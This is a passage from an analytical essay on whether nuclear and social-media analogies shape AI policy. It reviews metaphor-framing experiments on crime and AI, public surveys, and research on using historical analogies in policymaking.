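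The evidence is thinnest for **deterrence and arms treaties**. No government is known to have adopted Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The only evidence that the US-China incident channel copied a nuclear precedent is an unnamed official's remark about the hotline to Moscow. Two governments that fear accidents might well have thought of a telephone line without that precedent.

The comparison to the **atomic scientists** is mainly about conscience, and outsiders can't tell whether it shaped someone's decision to resign. In the one example that involves legislation, Senator Edward Markey used the comparison to justify his bills, which came before it.

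These judgments may exaggerate the difference in influence between the social media and nuclear analogies. Courts and legislatures publish complaints, rulings and successive drafts of bills, which makes copying easy to spot. National security officials publish very little, so a nuclear analogy could have had as much influence in a closed meeting without leaving a public record.

Whether an analogy shaped a policy does not determine whether the policy is good. The social media precedent shaped the three-hour reminder, but the reminder may still be a poor rule. The Genesis Mission could succeed even though its slogan had little to do with its design.

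These comparisons had little influence on some important decisions. Hatz notes that the European Union's AI Act draws on risk management from product-safety law. That is also an analogy in a sense, but people don't invoke it in speeches.

### Beasts, viruses and public opinion

A comparison that did not guide its user might still persuade other people. The best-known evidence that comparisons can persuade is *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), in which 485 American students read a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same statistics in both versions. Asked what the city should do, 74% of the "beast" readers emphasised enforcement, such as more police and prisons, compared with 56% of the "virus" readers. The others favoured social reform,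 such as better schools and less poverty. Only 15 students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

A second experiment changed only one word and found a similar gap. Three others suggest how the effect might work. It disappeared when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a neutral report, so the word alone was not enough. After reading the beast metaphor, 40% of people chose to look into the police or prisons next, compared with 22% after the virus metaphor. The metaphor didn't affect that choice when it came in the last sentence of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that people use an early metaphor to organise the information that follows. If so, a senator's opening remark about social media might matter more than the same remark at the end of a hearing.

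Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, objected that the original experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether "beast" had made people harsher or "virus" had made them milder. They added a report that simply called crime a problem and ran four experiments, the first in the Netherlands and the rest in the United States. They found no effect of the metaphor. In the two experiments that asked for opinions beforehand, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever word the report used.

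| Experiment | Participants | Favoured enforcement after "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, students | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word changed | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| 2014, Dutch | 253 | 79% | 84% |
| 2014, American | 259 | 51% | 60% |
| 2014, American, no questions beforehand | 252 | 60% | 58% |
| 2014, American, large sample | 1,026 | 53% | 55% |

The 2014 percentages come from participants' first choice among five listed measures, whereas in 2011 participants wrote their own suggestions. The 2014 totals include readers of the neutral report. In the largest experiment, 56% of those readers favoured enforcement, slightly more than in either metaphor group.

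The different method might explain the different results, but *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) had found an effect when people chose from a list. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that opinions about crime had shifted and that the metaphors still had an influence. They also reanalysed the 2014 data with a new way of classifying the answers and found the effect there. There may have been good reasons for the new classification, but the result is less convincing because it depends on that change.

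A German replication with 115 participants has the same weakness. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, found the expected difference when they left out the 26% of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. The difference was not statistically significant when they followed the original procedure and included those answers. Metaphors may well affect opinions about crime, but the effect is probably smaller and less reliable than the 18-point gap reported in 2011 suggests.

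### Experiments on AI

Most Americans don't seem to think of AI as a bomb. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of these into 20 groups. The largest were tool (10%), brain (10%) and search engine (9%), and others included assistant, genie, child and thief. None of the 20 was about nuclear weapons, an arms race or social media.

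The answers Cheng and colleagues collected show that few people would mention the Manhattan Project unprompted, so a politician who mentions it is introducing the idea. The question partly explains this, because it asked how AI works, and someone who sees ChatGPT as a search engine might still want an international treaty. People's metaphors helped predict their trust in AI and willingness to use it, but the study did not ask about policy.

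*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes the experiment that came closest to testing the arms race comparison, which was part of a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Center for the Governance of AI. Some participants read one of three short news articles. In one, a national security official wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

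Only Musk's warning had a clear effect. According to the survey's report, it led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. No article significantly changed support for cooperation with China. Since Hawking's article also warned of war and had no such effect, the difference may have come from the speaker or the wording. The experiment couldn't measure the effect of the arms race idea because all participants, including those who read no article, had already been told that an arms race was beginning.

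Other experiments confirm that presentation can affect opinions about AI, but they don't compare historical cases:

- Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found more support for AI among people who read about it as social progress than among those who read about it as Pandora's box.
- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating it, in a sample of 2,142 Americans.
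- *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least.
- FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes surveys of 7,867 Americans, but all the messages in them dealt with how AI works and the bias in it.

An actual incident may persuade people better than a precedent. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), researchers planned to start with people's present worries about AI and then move to catastrophic risks, but found they first needed an example of real harm to make those risks plausible. They used the Hugging Face break-in. Participants responded by mentioning films and television programmes, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The script had mentioned Hollywood, which may have prompted these responses.

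Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares AI with nuclear weapons for some people and with social media for others, and measures which policies they support. It would not be difficult to run. Participants would all read the same facts about AI, with a nuclear comparison, a social media comparison or no comparison, and then rate their support for licensing, a treaty, public funding and liability. The group with no comparison would be essential, as the dispute over crime shows.

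The experiment would also need to be large. Researchers would need roughly 110 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like 74% versus 56%, and nearly 1,600 per group for a five-point gap around an even split. Even then, they would learn only how the public reacts, and an official who has worked on AI for years might respond quite differently.

### Five points at which metaphors affect policy

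Opinion polls capture only part of what a comparison can do. Matthijs Maas, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, collects 55 ways of describing AI and identifies five points at which such descriptions can affect a technology and its regulation:

- **Invention.** Engineers kept working on electric cars in the early 2000s partly because they thought of them as computers on wheels.
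- **Research on a technology's effects.** Comparing software code with legal texts encouraged lawyers to study what code does to society.
- **The political agenda.** Vivid accounts of injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, but this approach has worked less well against autonomous weapons.
- **The choice of policy.** If AI is a product, product-safety law looks like the answer, although it may miss dangers that arise during development.
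- **Legislation and court rulings.** If an image generator is a collage tool, it looks like a copyright infringer. If it is more like an inspector who measures paintings, training it may be lawful.

Most of these examples rest on other scholars' arguments that a metaphor mattered, and they don't rule out other causes. They still show that an analogy can matter without dictating a decision. The nuclear comparison seems to have mainly influenced the agenda. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (2024), nuclear weapons were "the obvious analogue" when policymakers began to ask whether generative AI would change the world or destroy it. The comparison helped make extinction a respectable subject for governments, though they have not built the institutions it suggests.

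The social media analogy has had more influence in the courts, where judges normally reason from earlier cases. A judge has to decide whether a chatbot is more like a product or a speaker, and then publish the reasons. Later courts will rely on that published comparison even if the judge also had private motives.

### A defence of imperfect analogies

Most critics of the nuclear comparison list ways AI differs from a bomb. Hatz replies that much of the research doesn't depend on a close similarity between the two. The 43 works under review use nuclear history in three other ways.

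The nuclear analogy supplies concepts for analyzing competition in AI. One study combines the logic of a nuclear arms race, in which each side's efforts to become more secure threaten the other, with models of companies racing for a patent. It finds that investment in safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. The model relies on nuclear theory but doesn't require the assumption that AI is a weapon. Most of the scholars in the review reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because the technology has many civilian uses.

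Nuclear history also shows what is unlikely to work. After studying how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that developers shouldn't put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful AI and count on secrecy to give them time, since rivals would be close behind. If a nuclear inspection system succeeded because uranium is hard to copy, that difference from software is also a good reason to doubt a system for inspecting software.

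Finally, historical precedents can widen the range of options policymakers consider. In 1946 the American government seriously proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants. That precedent makes it harder to dismiss an international monopoly over AI chips as something no government would consider, though it may still be a bad idea.

This defence of the research is convincing, except that Hatz reviewed only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history and made recommendations. The review can therefore show how researchers use the analogy, but not whether they would have learned more from aviation or finance, or without any analogy. Hatz also notes the objection that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can check how it would have gone otherwise.

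### Whether the defence works for politicians

Hatz distinguishes these three uses from copying a nuclear policy directly, which requires AI and nuclear technology to be closely similar. Many politicians and executives want to copy one. When commissioners ask for a "Manhattan Project-like program", or OpenAI's founders for something like an IAEA, they are recommending an institution because it worked before. By Hatz's reasoning, the differences between the two technologies then weaken their case.

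Politicians do sometimes use analogies in the ways that Hatz defends, with uneven results. Concepts lose detail when politicians borrow them. "Race" stands for a complicated theory, but speakers at Senate hearings usually leave out the part about how racing makes both sides less safe. Senators don't have to define a borrowed term or answer reviewers who disagree, as scholars do.

Warnings from history are more effective, at least when the failure is recent and the politicians had a part in it. Senators described their own record on social media as a mistake, which made it harder for them to tell the public to trust technology companies again. Politicians seldom treat nuclear failures as warnings in the same way. Those in America who invoke the Manhattan Project rarely mention that its secrets leaked or that Germany, the rival it was meant to beat, had dropped out of the race.

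There is also reasonably good evidence that analogies can widen the options policymakers consider. Lindsey Graham's comparison with nuclear power plants helped make licences for AI a policy option in 2023, and by December 2026 three major proposals in Congress would let a regulator block dangerous models, though the AI incidents of 2026 probably did more to prompt those proposals. But an analogy can narrow the options just as easily. Someone who accepts that America is in a race with China will tend to see a negotiated limit as a way of losing.

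A poor analogy in a journal article wastes some of readers' time, and another scholar can correct it, but one in a budget or treaty can commit governments for decades. Section 230, which Congress wrote with online bulletin boards in mind, is still in force thirty years later. It therefore seems fair to hold politicians to a higher standard than Hatz sets for researchers, at least before they turn a comparison into law.

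### Advice for using analogies better

Maas doesn't think there is one correct metaphor for AI, and recommends a better process for choosing among them, in which people ask which features each metaphor emphasises and hides, what else they could have compared AI with, and which policies and coalitions each choice favours.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to American officials, advised decision-makers to write down what they knew, what was unclear and what they were presuming, and then to list the likenesses and differences between past and present before discussing what to do. Had the commissioners done this before their 2024 call for an AGI race, they would have listed the American lead in chips as known and China's supposed sprint for AGI as presumed. They might still have wanted the programme, but they would have had to defend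 it as a precaution from the start.

Another common suggestion is to compare several past cases. For chip controls, Maas mentions the American limits on exporting high-performance computers in the 1990s, a precedent that gets much less attention than uranium. Those limits were written as if a fast-changing technology were static, and limits on computing power now have the same problem. An official who considered only uranium might not have noticed it.

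Some evidence suggests that this kind of comparison helps. Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner (1999) had management students read two business cases that illustrated the same negotiating strategy. Students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later negotiation as those who considered each case separately. Comparing the cases seems to have drawn students' attention to their shared structure and away from their surface details.

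Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested something closer to policymaking in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). They asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight real conflicts, which they had disguised. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Others listed as many similar past cases as they could, rated how similar each was and noted how it had ended. An administrator then derived a forecast from each expert's notes, and 46% of these forecasts were right. The figure was 60% for experts who had thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one, though these experts may have been better forecasters anyway.

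These results are encouraging, but the procedure still produced more wrong forecasts than right ones overall, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI policy or on legislators. The participants also had good reason to want an accurate answer, whereas a politician who has already chosen a policy may only want a persuasive one and could search a longer list of precedents for it. The advice is therefore likely to help most before anyone has announced a position, and when the people listing the precedents have no stake in the result.

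The crime experiments suggest another precaution, which takes little effort. Steen and colleagues learned more by including a version with no metaphor. A committee could similarly ask for each proposal in plain terms, without mention of Oppenheimer or Facebook. For example, it could ask, "Should a regulator be able to stop the release of a model that can break into computer systems?" If a proposal seems convincing only with its historical comparison attached, the committee should ask what the comparison adds.
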